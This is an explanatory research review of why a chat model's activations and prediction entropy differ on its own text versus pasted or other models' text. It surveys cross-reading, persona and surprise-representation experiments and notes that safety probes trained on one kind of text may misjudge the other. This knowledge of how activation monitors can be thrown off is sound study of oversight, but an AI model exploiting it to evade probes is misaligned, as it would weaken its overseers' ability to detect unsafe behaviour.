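# Why language model activations differ on self-generated and externally supplied text

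## What activations depend on, and how surprise is measured

For each word or word fragment in its input, a large language model computes a series of long vectors, called activations, and uses the last one to calculate a probability for each possible next word. Researchers train small classifiers on these activations to detect properties of a text, in some cases to catch unsafe behaviour that the written output would not reveal. But activations depend on more than a text's content. They can also differ between text that the model generated and text that a person or another model wrote, even when both answer the same question, so a classifier trained on one kind of text may misjudge the other.

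*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) compared chat models on each other's answers to twenty questions, including "What causes thunder and lightning?" Suppose a chat model answers this question, and so does a person who has not seen the model's answer. A researcher builds two transcripts that are identical up to the end of the question, puts one answer in each, and records the same model's activations on both. The activations will differ because the words differ. But a difference that follows authorship across many questions on unrelated subjects needs further explanation. The model's own wording may be easier for it to predict, or may have a recognizable style. The model may also compute something like a judgement of authorship, or detect that somebody has inserted text into its turn of the conversation.

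The network's design rules out a simpler explanation than any of these, that it keeps a hidden record of which tokens the model produced. A short description of how the network works shows why.

### From text to activations

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens (whole words, fragments, punctuation marks) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each number into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B and 80 in Llama-3.1-70B. Every position in the text has its own running sum, the residual stream, to which each layer adds. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, write $h_i^{(l)}$ for the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$. One layer then does this:

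$$h_i^{(l)\prime} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \sum_{\text{heads } a} \mathrm{ATTN}^{(a)}\left(h_i^{(l-1)};\ \{h_j^{(l-1)}\}_{j \le i}\right)$$

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l)\prime} + \mathrm{MLP}\left(h_i^{(l)\prime}\right)$$

The attention heads combine information only from position $i$ and earlier positions, which makes the model causal. The second component, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on position $i$ alone. The equations omit some normalization steps that make no difference here. After the top layer, the model converts the stream at position $i$ into probabilities for the token at position $i+1$.

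Each attention head computes a key and a value from the vector at each earlier position. The key determines how much weight the position gets, and the value is the content it contributes. The software stores the keys and values in the KV cache and reuses them for later tokens, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for all the preceding text each time it generates a token.

A chat model receives a whole conversation as one sequence of tokens. Role markers, which are special tokens of the chat format, indicate where each user and assistant turn begins and ends. They reflect only how software laid out the transcript. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), a post about training software, shows by example that the format of the Qwen3 models puts the output of an external tool inside a user turn. Anyone who controls the layout can also place text after the marker that opens the assistant's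 turn and have the model continue from it. Such text is called a prefill.

The classifiers in question are mostly linear probes. To build one, a researcher collects activations from texts with known labels and fits a direction $w$ in activation space that separates the labels, usually by logistic regression. A new text gets a score by projection onto that direction, and a threshold $\theta$ turns the score into a verdict:

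$$a = w^{\top}\bar h, \qquad \hat y = 1 \text{ if } a \ge \theta, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $\bar h$ is the activation at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the text; other probes score each token separately. Ji-An and colleagues fitted such a direction at each layer, using 600 short first-person descriptions of morally acceptable or unacceptable acts. Because the score is a dot product, anything that moves the activations along $w$ changes the score, even if it is unrelated to the labels.

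### Why the network keeps no record of authorship

During generation, the network outputs probabilities for the next token, a separate routine draws one token from them, and that token's number becomes the next input. The network computes activations at the new token's position only after receiving this input. It therefore processes each token of its own answer the same way it processes a prompt token, as a number that comes from outside the network.

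Now suppose that a model has sampled an answer and that somebody pastes the same tokens after the same preceding tokens in a new session. At the bottom of the network, the vector at each position depends on the token's number and on its place in the sequence, and both agree between the sessions. The first layer combines these vectors using weights that have not changed, so its results agree too. The second layer starts from agreeing inputs, and so on to the top. In general

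$$h_i^{(l)} = F_l(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_i)$$

where $x_1$ to $x_i$ are the tokens so far and the weights fix the function $F_l$. The function has no further input that could hold the origin of a token. The KV cache adds none, because the stored keys and values are themselves computed from the same vectors and come out the same on replay. Text that follows the answer cannot change anything either, since attention only runs backwards.

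People who check the work of remote computing providers rely on this. *DiFR* (2025) describes a verifier that takes a provider's finished output, feeds prompt and output back through the model as a single input, and obtains the activations at all positions at once to compare with the provider's. *VeriLLM* (2025) and *TOPLOC* (2025) replace token-by-token generation by one pass over the full text in the same way. (This literature uses "prefill" for the pass over the prompt. To keep it apart from inserted assistant text, "prompt processing" is the better name for that pass.)

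The argument implies that if a person happens to write, token for token, the answer that the model sampled, neither a probe nor the model can tell the two apart. This holds even if the model plans its answer. At the positions of the question, the model may well represent the answer it is going to give, but that representation is also determined by the preceding tokens, so it is present in both sessions. It can expose a pasted answer only if that answer departs from the plan.

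Any difference in activations between self-generated and external text must therefore come from the tokens themselves or the tokens before them. An experiment by Ji-An and colleagues shows both effects. They gave models example sentences labeled according to the model's own activations along a chosen direction, then an instruction to imitate one label. The model either wrote the next sentence or received one drawn at random from a dataset, whose wording could not depend on the instruction. Activations shifted toward the requested label even on the random sentences, where only the context could have caused the shift. The shift was much larger when the model wrote the sentence.

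### Where identical text gives different activations

The argument assumes exact arithmetic, identical tokens and an identical context, but each of these assumptions can fail in practice. Engineers who train models by reinforcement learning have studied these failures closely, because their methods assume that the training program gives each token the same probability it had when the model sampled it. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists numerical differences and changed token sequences as separate sources of mismatch with separate remedies.

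Numerical differences arise because computers round. In 16-bit arithmetic, $(a+b)+c$ may not equal $a+(b+c)$, so the order of additions affects the result. Generation and prompt processing arrange the same sums differently. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the different token probabilities that two programs with the same weights assign to differences in low-level routines, order of summation and precision. Results vary even on a single server, mainly because changing load alters how many requests it processes together, according to an analysis by Thinking Machines quoted by Willison (2025).

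Usually the effect is small. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares a text-generating program with a training program on the same weights of Qwen3-8B. Along one sampled sentence, the log-probabilities are nearly equal at most positions, but after "The problem states" the generating program continued with "that", while the training program ranked a colon and line breaks highest. In a training run of Qwen3-1.7B, the mean log-probability gap stayed small, but the largest gaps came near 1.0. Because these gaps are between two different programs, they may overstate the difference between generation and prompt processing within one program. When the two programs shared model code and summed in a fixed order, their log-probabilities matched bit for bit, as the argument from identical tokens implies.

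In a more relevant comparison, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, ran three models with and without a KV cache on the same hardware. The two runs produced different text in all 31,500 pairs in 16-bit arithmetic, but no tokens changed in a smaller 32-bit test, which is consistent with rounding as the cause. Rounding does not fit some of the other 16-bit results, which include an average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) above 10 and first-layer activations in Mistral that were almost unrelated between runs. These large gaps more likely arose because the runs had emitted different tokens and were then processing different text. Rounding more plausibly explains the results of their shorter 16-bit test, where the divergence was 0.11 to 0.12 and about 1% of tokens changed. A researcher can avoid this problem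 by saving both answers and passing both through the model as prompts, so that they undergo the same kind of rounding.

Tokens can change even when the text on the screen stays the same, which makes the change easy to miss. A tokenizer splits a given string in one standard way, but a model can sample another split. LMSYS gives the example of a model that generates "Hel" and "lo"; software stores the string "Hello", and on re-entry the tokenizer produces a single token. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes "H" plus "AVING" coming back as "HAV" plus "ING". Tool calls can change more, because software parses them and writes them out again with different spacing, sometimes correcting errors. The remedy is to store token numbers instead of strings. Non-standard splits then survive in the model's own text but never occur in text that came through the tokenizer, so in studies of authorship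 they could in principle reveal which text the model wrote.

The context can also change unintentionally. Reasoning models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and according to LMSYS, the default chat formats of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 delete any reasoning that precedes the latest user message. When the user writes again, the model processes its earlier answer without the reasoning that led to it. A missing or altered system prompt, the block of instructions at the start of a conversation, has a similar effect. Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write under eight personas set by system prompts, then process each text under each persona. Although the model had written all the text itself, its next-token probabilities were most concentrated when the two personas matched. Self-generated text moved to another context is no longer on-policy, meaning that the model did not sample it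 from its current context.

Steering a model means adding a vector to its activations while it runs, so the activations no longer depend only on the tokens and weights. When Asvin G. and Lindsey added such vectors in the lower half of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the concentration of its next-token probabilities changed. Text sampled during steering comes from the altered probabilities, and replaying it later without the vector does not reproduce the original activations or probabilities.

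### Surprise, entropy and perplexity

With a hidden record excluded, the plainest candidate for a systematic difference is predictability. Let $P_t(v)$ be the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at position $t$, before that token arrives. The surprise of the token $x_t$ that does arrive, and the entropy of the prediction, are

$$S_t = -\log P_t(x_t), \qquad H_t = -\sum_v P_t(v)\log P_t(v)$$

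With natural logarithms both come out in nats. A token with probability 1 has a surprise of zero, one with probability 0.5 a surprise of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 a surprise of 4.61. Entropy does not depend on which token arrives. It is the average surprise to be expected if the next token really is a draw from the model's own probabilities. The perplexity of a text of $n$ tokens is the exponential of its mean surprise:

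$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} S_t\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

Suppose that the answer about thunder has reached "because sound travels", and that the model allows three continuations: "slower" with probability 0.7, "more" with 0.2 and "at" with 0.1. Their surprises are 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30 nats. The entropy weights each by its probability:

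$$0.7 \times 0.36 + 0.2 \times 1.61 + 0.1 \times 2.30 = 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

What the mean surprise turns out to be depends on who picks the token, and how.

| Who picks the token | Chances of the three tokens | Mean surprise (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, temperature 1 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| The model, temperature 0.5 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| The model, top token always | 1, 0, 0 | 0.36 | 1.4 |
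| An outside author | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 1.51 | 4.5 |

The sampling routine has a temperature setting, $T$, and draws token $v$ with a probability proportional to $P_t(v)^{1/T}$. At $T=1$ it uses the model's own probabilities, so mean surprise equals entropy by definition. Below 1 it draws likely tokens more often than those probabilities imply, which brings mean surprise below the entropy. As $T$ approaches zero, it always takes the top token. Above 1 it draws unlikely tokens more often, which raises mean surprise above the entropy; in the example, mean surprise is 1.09 nats at $T=2$. Top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens before the draw, also lowers mean surprise, to 0.64 nats in the example when the third token is discarded.

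So part of any gap between self-generated and external text may come from the sampling settings. The effect also compounds as the text gets longer. Asvin G. and Lindsey had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B (the model before chat training) continue passages of web text. At temperature 1, the model's entropy stayed roughly level as the text grew. At lower temperatures it fell as unsurprising tokens accumulated in the context, and at high temperatures it rose.

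For an outside author who picks tokens with probabilities $q$ while the model predicts $p$, the mean surprise splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim q}[-\log p_v] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first part is the author's own unpredictability, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the extra surprise caused by the model's wrong expectations about this author. For the outside author in the table, they are 1.09 and 0.42 nats. A single token hardly separates this author from the model, since either may write "slower", but a passage can. If every position were like this one, the mean surprise over 100 tokens would be 0.80 ± 0.07 nats for the model's own text and 1.51 ± 0.08 nats for the outside author's.

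The divergence is never negative, but external text can still be less surprising on average than the model's own text if its author is predictable enough. Text from an author who always wrote "slower" would have a mean surprise of 0.36 nats, less than half that of the model's own text at temperature 1. Real examples include passages the model has memorized, stock phrases, and formulaic answers from another model with similar training. Sampled text is on average as surprising as the model's probabilities imply, as long as the temperature is 1 and the context is intact. External text is usually more surprising, but sometimes less.

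A model has the information it needs to register the difference. At position $t$, the new token enters the residual stream, and attention can read position $t-1$, where the prediction formed, but only its state from one layer below. The definitions do not determine whether the network uses this information or how high the entropy is. A model could be as uncertain on its own text as on external text, with only the surprise differing.

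## Chat models reading their own and each other's answers

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct predicts the next token with far more certainty in its own chat answers than in ordinary web text. Asvin G. and Lindsey started conversations with it from 30 questions and had a small Qwen model write the user's follow-ups. The median entropy of Llama's next-token distribution was 0.02 nats over its own output and 1.74 nats over web text. A distribution with 99.7% on one token and 0.3% on another has an entropy of about 0.02 nats, while 1.74 nats corresponds to a choice among five or six equally likely tokens.

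This contrast alone is weak evidence about authorship, because the two kinds of text also differ in format and topic. Web text has no role markers and can be about anything, while the chats were mostly explanations of familiar subjects. A model could produce the same two numbers if it were just more confident about textbook explanations, or about anything after the marker that opens its turn.

### Five models and twenty questions

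The comparison on twenty questions holds format and topic fixed. Most ask for a standard explanation, such as how vaccines work or what causes earthquakes. Five chat models answered the questions, and each then read all five sets of answers, including its own, as finished input. The answers appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn, or in plain text without a chat format.

Each chat model had its lowest entropy on the answers it had written. The base model showed no such gap. Entropy fell mainly when text was in the assistant's turn, and it fell further there when the text was the model's own. A study that compares a model's answers in the assistant's turn with human text in the user's turn therefore mixes the effect of the role marker with the effect of authorship.

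A chat model's next-token predictions have lower entropy after a stretch of its own text than after a stretch of another model's text on the same question. This result goes beyond the fact that a model assigns high probability to its own tokens, because entropy, unlike surprise, does not depend on which token comes next.

Could the pattern arise without any special relation between a model and its own writing? One writer's prose may be easier for every reader, and one reader may be more confident about everything. Let $H_r(w)$ be the mean entropy of reader $r$ on the answers of writer $w$. If only these two influences existed, then

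$$H_r(w) = \mu + \alpha_r + \beta_w$$

where $\mu$ is an overall average, $\alpha_r$ is the reader's general uncertainty and $\beta_w$ is the difficulty of the writer's text. All readers would then agree on the easiest writer, the one with the smallest $\beta_w$. Five readers could not each have their minimum on a different writer, namely themselves. The observed pattern needs a further term that depends on the pairing of reader and writer.

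For two models A and B, the size of that term follows from averaging the two gaps, which cancels both $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\{[H_A(B) - H_A(A)] + [H_B(A) - H_B(B)]\Big\}$$

In an invented example, model A has an entropy of 0.30 nats on its own answers and 0.50 on B's, while model B has 0.60 on its own and 0.70 on A's. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.10, so the average advantage of own text is 0.15 nats. Half the difference between the gaps is 0.05 nats, which is how much harder B's answers are for both models. Each gap compares entropies from the same model because models from different families split text into different tokens, so their entropies per token are not directly comparable.

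Some text is easier to predict regardless of which model reads it. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama2-13B-chat both assign much lower perplexity to answers by GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and the two models themselves than to human answers to the same questions. An experiment that compared Mistral's own answers only with human ones would therefore overstate the effect of authorship, because model-written answers are easier to predict in general. Having chat models read each other's answers as well as their own avoids this problem.

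The pairing term does not rule out every alternative explanation. If the models that wrote the answers sampled at a temperature below 1, unsurprising tokens would accumulate and add to the advantage of a model's own text, even without any recognition of authorship. The term also does not show whether the reading model responds to wording, content or the order in which an answer makes its points.

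### Does post-training lower entropy everywhere?

Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model, makes the model's output less varied, an effect called entropy collapse. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured it with the branching factor, which is the exponential of the mean entropy per token. Perplexity is the same calculation with surprise in place of entropy. In the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, chat models had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base versions, and at the start of an answer it could drop by as much as from 12 to 1.2. A two- to fivefold reduction lowers mean entropy by 0.7 to 1.6 nats per token.

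Chat models may therefore be more certain about all text, but each model in this comparison was continuing its own output, so the comparison doesn't show what happens on external text. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that during reinforcement learning, the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B also fell on prompts, which the model had not written. It fell more on competition mathematics, which resembled the training problems, than on general instructions. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) measured entropy at the first token of the answer, where the distribution depends only on the prompt, and found that it fell steadily with training. When the researchers split the training data by reward and trained on each part, the high-reward part produced much lower entropy than the low-reward part.

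The rival explanation is therefore partly right, since entropy also falls on text the model did not write, but it does not explain the cross-reading result. A uniform fall changes only $\alpha_r$, the reader's general uncertainty, and leaves the differences between writers unchanged. A proportional fall would shrink those differences. The base model has no own-text gap, so post-training can create one only by lowering entropy more on the model's own answers than on other models' answers.

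Another experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests how this might happen. The base model Llama-3-70B wrote answers, but whenever its top token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. These interventions came mostly near the beginning and quickly reduced the branching factor. The base model thus already makes confident predictions along certain paths, and a few assistant-style words lead it onto them. Post-training may largely teach a model to enter such paths without help. Its own answers stay on them, while another model's answer, even a similar one, sometimes leaves them.

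Asvin G. and Lindsey propose a related feedback loop. Post-training makes the model more confident on text in the assistant's format, so it assigns high probability to more of its own tokens, and these high-probability tokens in turn make its next prediction more confident. They offer this as a possibility and have not tested whether it explains what happens in training.

Entropy can also rise on external text without post-training. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an output with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then declined again as the model continued, in both base and chat models. Short messages reporting an unexpected event also raised the branching factor, most of all in the models with the least post-training. These findings are compatible with the flat result for the base model in the cross-reading, because a chat model's fluent explanation of earthquakes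 is ordinary text to a base model, whereas random tokens fit nothing it has learned. Chat models differ from base models in that they also respond to the much smaller differences between one competent answer and another.

### Model size and training stage

The gap between reading other models' answers and reading its own grew with a model's size, from near zero at about 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats at 70 billion. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore had about 10% to 50% more effective choices per token (the branching factor) on other models' answers than on its own. This gap is much smaller than the 1.72 nats between the medians for chat output and web text, which suggests that format and topic account for most of the difference between those two kinds of text.

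Asvin G. and Lindsey also report that entropy is three to four times lower on-policy than off-policy across model families and sizes. For the large models, this ratio agrees with the gap in nats. For example, entropies of 0.10 nats on a model's own text and 0.35 on other text would fit both. The ratio is hard to reconcile with the near-zero gap in the smallest models, because both could hold only if the two entropies were also close to zero. The ratio probably describes the larger models better.

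To see when in training the effect appears, they used OLMo-3 32B, whose developers publish intermediate versions. The base model is trained in three further stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then raises the probability of the better answer in a pair relative to the worse one. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model samples its own answers and receives a reward for good ones.

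Fine-tuning and DPO produced some of the advantage for the model's own text, although both stages used text from elsewhere and the model first trained on its own samples in the last stage, reinforcement learning. Preference training also seemed to spread the effect beyond the assistant's turn, which Asvin G. and Lindsey found surprising and could not fully explain. They leave open whether reinforcement learning could add a different kind of recognition, so the stage comparison doesn't settle what that stage contributes.

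Other work on the same family of models suggests that findings from one sequence of training stages may not apply to others. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-3 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. One line, Think, learns to write out its reasoning before answering, and another, Instruct, answers directly. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor on story writing in the older OLMo-2.

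| Model | What changed | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | Branching factor | −42.3% | −20.5% | not measured | Yang and colleagues |
| OLMo-2 13B | Branching factor | −14.9% | −25.6% | not measured | Yang and colleagues |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | Diversity of meaning, % of base | −62 | −4 | +4 | Karouzos and colleagues |
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | Diversity of meaning, % of base | −38 | −23 | −5 | Karouzos and colleagues |

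The training stage that reduces output diversity most differs between the two sizes of OLMo-2. In OLMo-3, the Think line loses most of its diversity in fine-tuning, on reasoning traces from only two other models, while the Instruct line loses more of it in DPO. A third line, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept 93% of its diversity. Training data and model size can therefore matter as much as the training stage, although these figures measure only output diversity and cannot show how a gap between own and external text develops.

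The cross-reading covers a narrow range of conditions. Its questions are short and mostly have standard answers, which may push all five models towards similar text and make the gap smaller than it would be for stories or personal advice. Asvin G. and Lindsey acknowledge that their models were well behind the most capable ones, and Llama 3.1 dates from July 2024. They also did not test agents, whose own output alternates with file contents and tool results. Newer models that reason at length could behave differently. On multiple-choice questions, Yang and colleagues found a lower branching factor in models trained to reason than in ordinary Llama chat models, even at equal output length. But branching factor describes a model's entropy on its own text, and the gap depends just as much on how the model responds to text from elsewhere.

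### One model under several personas

Changing the author in the cross-reading experiments also changes the model, whereas the persona experiments keep the model fixed. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had its lowest entropy when the reading persona matched the writing persona, so a fixed signature of the model's weights cannot explain the reduction. The reduction depends on whether the text is what the model would write in its present context. It was strongest for the default Assistant, the character that post-training mainly shapes.

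Writing alone, G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, extended this to 22 personas, from librarian and professor to pirate and dragon. Under each persona, the same Llama model summarized 30 news articles in one sentence each. For persona $p$, the entropy gap is

$$\Delta H_p = H_{\text{Asst}}(\text{text}_p) - H_p(\text{text}_p)$$

Both terms use the same sentences, read once under the default prompt and once under the persona's own, so differences in the sentences' general difficulty largely cancel. The gap was larger for personas whose system prompts moved the model's layer-5 activations further from their state under the default prompt (correlation 0.66). That distance also correlated at 0.73 with how much better a persona predicted its own summaries than the Assistant predicted them.

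These correlations relate output probabilities to activations recorded while the model read system prompts. "You are a pirate" moves the model's internal state further than "You are a librarian", and its predictions move accordingly. The correlations do not compare activations on texts by different authors. The entropies also come from an unusual setting, because each summary appeared in a user message that asked the model whether it had written the summary. The default Assistant tended to disclaim summaries with a large gap. But it also disclaimed famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, which it read at very low entropy, so low entropy alone does not make the model claim a text.

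A smaller experiment by G. used surprise to track how the difference changed from token to token. The model described what it thinks about when looking at the stars, in the voice of a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant. It was then given each answer under the matching prompt and under "You are a helpful assistant". Over the first 20 tokens, average surprise was two to three times higher under the generic prompt. By token 80 the two averages were much closer. Since the average includes all earlier tokens, the difference at individual tokens must have narrowed sooner. The model apparently adapts to an unfamiliar voice within a few dozen tokens, at least when the voice is as distinctive as a pirate's.

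The first token had a surprise of 15 to 22 nats even under the matching prompt, which seems too high to be explained by the openness of the question, the cause G. proposes. For sampled text, the average surprise should be close to the entropy of the distribution, which cannot exceed 11.8 nats for Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. A misplaced formatting token at the start of the answer would be a more plausible cause. It would affect both curves about equally, so the comparison over later tokens is probably still valid.

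### From output entropy to activations

All these results concern probabilities at the output, whereas a probe reads activations, often from a layer in the middle of the network. After the last layer $L$, the model normalizes the residual stream, multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ to obtain one score per vocabulary token, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_{t+1} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\left(h_t^{(L)}\right)\right)$$

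Nothing else enters this calculation. Two identical final-layer vectors give identical entropies, so a difference in entropy proves that the final-layer vectors differ.

A difference in entropy between self-generated and external text does not imply that the activations differ along a direction that a linear probe could find. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and let $z$ be the difference between their scores. On its own text, the model strongly favors one token or the other, with $z$ equal to $+6$ or $-6$ equally often. On external text, $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often. The entropies are 0.02 and 0.58 nats, but the average of $z$ is zero in both cases, so a probe that reads the mean activation along this axis would give the same result for both. In a real network, the activations might differ along other directions, but the entropies alone are not enough to establish this.

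Entropy can also change in the last layer alone. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies a few final-layer neurons that have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the token scores. These neurons write into directions that $W_U$ maps to nearly zero. Their output still makes the vector longer, so the normalization step divides the whole vector by a larger number, including the part that determines the scores. If that divisor grows by 20%, all scores shrink as they would at a sampling temperature of 1.2. Entropy rises while the order of the tokens stays the same. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons in GPT-2 Small to their average values, either letting the normalization scale change or holding it fixed. Holding it fixed removed much of the effect of the six entropy neurons they had selected and made no significant difference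 for 100 random ones.

A chat model could therefore, in principle, be more certain on its own text because of its last layer, with no comparable difference in its middle layers. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence against this in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They found largely the same entropy neurons in base and post-trained versions of Llama and Mistral models, and concluded that these neurons do not explain the difference in confidence between versions. But the same neurons can be more active on one text than on another, and they did not compare self-generated with external text, so the last layer might still explain why a model is more certain on its own text.

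Entropy in the middle layers can even change in the opposite direction to entropy at the output. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares entropy layer by layer in math models before and after reinforcement learning. In the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy drops below 2.5 nats by layer 10. In the trained version, it stays above 5 nats until somewhere between layers 15 and 20, even though reinforcement learning typically makes the final predictions more certain. The paper compares two versions of a model rather than text by two authors, but its results show that the state of a middle layer can't be inferred from the output entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey also searched the activations of Llama-3.1-70B for a representation of surprise.

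## How Llama-3.1-70B represents surprise in its own and in other text

Asvin G. and Lindsey began with eight quantities that the model might track. At position $t$, three of them are the surprise $S_t$ of the current token, the entropy $H_t$ of the prediction for that token, and the entropy $H_{t+1}$ of the prediction for the next one. A fourth, excess surprise, is the difference $S_t - H_t$, which is positive when the current token is more surprising than average under the model's prediction. The other four are the surprise of the previous token, the entropy one step further ahead, and moving averages of surprise and of entropy.

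### Sorting activations by surprise

To test whether activations vary with surprise, researchers sorted the vectors at layer 21 of 80 by how surprising the incoming token was. They divided the sorted vectors into 20 or 40 bins with equal numbers of tokens and averaged the vectors in each bin. Topic, grammar and position vary within every bin, so averaging cancels much of their influence. The averages, called centroids, lay along a curve in order from least to most surprising. If surprise made no difference, they would all have been near one point. The other seven quantities also produced ordered curves.

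An ordered curve doesn't prove that the model computes surprise itself, because surprising tokens tend to be of certain kinds. For example, the first fragment of a rare name is harder to predict than the last. A direction that separates the beginnings of words from their endings would therefore put the surprise bins roughly in order. The eight quantities are also related to one another, so the curve for one may partly reflect another.

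Independent work makes a real surprise signal more plausible, though none of it tests for exactly that signal. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) gave Llama 70B a decision task with rewards and split its activations into many components, called features. Some features correlated with temporal difference errors, which measure how far a reward estimate has to be corrected after each step. This is a prediction error in the residual stream of a similar model, but it concerns rewards, and a model might track those without tracking how surprising each word is.

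A surprising token might also knock the activations off course in no particular direction. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured something close to this in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The method draws a straight line through the middle-layer activations of the three preceding words, extends it by one step, and measures the distance from there to the actual activation. Over about 10,000 words of stories, this distance was almost unrelated to surprise in GPT-2, with a correlation of only 0.044. A surprise signal would more likely lie in the direction in which the activations move, which the centroids are meant to capture.

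### Comparing directions and shapes

Asvin G. and Lindsey traced the curves in three conditions: the base model on web text, the instruct (chat) model on the same web text, and the instruct model on answers it generated in chat format. They compared the curves in two ways.

The first is cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point the same way. For vectors $x$ and $y$,

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

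Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The researchers centered each curve by subtracting an average from its centroids, then compared centroids that represented the same number of nats of surprise and averaged the cosines.

The second measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), ignores direction and compares shape. For each curve, one makes a table of the dot products between all pairs of its centered centroids. If $K$ and $L$ are the tables for two curves, then

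$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

Rotating a whole curve doesn't change the dot products within it, so CKA stays the same. For example, suppose a curve has four centroids at −3, −1, 1 and 3 on the horizontal axis of a plane, and a 90-degree rotation moves them onto the vertical axis. Each centroid then has a cosine of 0 with its rotated counterpart, but the CKA between the two curves is 1.

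On web text, the base and instruct models had similar directions for surprise and for most of the other quantities. On the instruct model's own output, its directions did not match the base model's, but the paper's main text and appendix give conflicting figures for this comparison.

| Compared with the base model on web text | Mean cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct model on web text (appendix) | 0.33 to 0.74 for seven quantities, 0.07 for $H_t$ | low only for $H_t$ (0.19) |
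| Instruct model on its own output (main text) | near 0 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Instruct model on its own output (appendix) | −0.06 to −0.38 | at least 0.79 for six quantities, 0.16 for $H_t$, 0.23 for $S_{t-1}$ |

The directions change in both accounts, but the accounts differ on whether the shape does. According to the appendix's figures, the curves for most quantities rotate but keep their shape. A CKA of 0.2 to 0.5 would mean that much of the shape is lost too, so "rotation" would not fully describe the change. The two sets of figures can't both describe the same calculation, and the published numbers aren't enough to determine which is right.

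Even the appendix's high CKA values are weaker evidence than they look, because two ordered curves get a high CKA almost automatically. If both curves are straight lines, CKA equals the squared correlation between the positions of their centroids. Four centroids at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on one line and at 1, 4, 9 and 16 on another have a CKA of 0.97, although they are spaced quite differently. So a value of 0.8 or more may show little more than that both curves run in order from low to high.

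Ordinary CKA can also overstate similarity. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it indicates similarity between unrelated random data when the vectors have many more dimensions than there are samples. This comparison uses 20 or 40 centroids in 8,192 dimensions. With 20 purely random vectors in each set, ordinary CKA would exceed 0.99. Real centroids are averages over many tokens and contain much less noise, so the inflation is probably far smaller, but a corrected version of the measure would remove the doubt.

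The negative cosines are also odd, because two unrelated directions in 8,192 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.01 of zero, whereas −0.38 means that the centroids point partly in opposite directions. Centering may explain this. The bins for $H_{t+1}$ covered only 0 to 0.93 nats in the instruct model's own output, while the model's median entropy on web text is 1.74 nats. Nearly every shared value is therefore low for web text but may be high for the model's own text.

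Suppose that activations move along the same direction $u$ in both kinds of text, by one unit per nat of entropy, and that the mean entropy is 0.2 nats in the model's own text and 2.0 nats in web text. If each curve is centered on its own mean, the centroids for 0.6 nats are at $+0.4u$ and $-1.4u$, so their cosine is −1 even though the direction has not changed. The centroids for 0.1 nats are at $-0.1u$ and $-1.9u$, so their cosine is +1. The average cosine then depends on how many of the shared entropy values fall on each side of 0.2 nats, and it could be near zero or negative without any rotation. Fitting the change in activation per nat separately in each kind of text and comparing the two fitted directions would avoid this problem.

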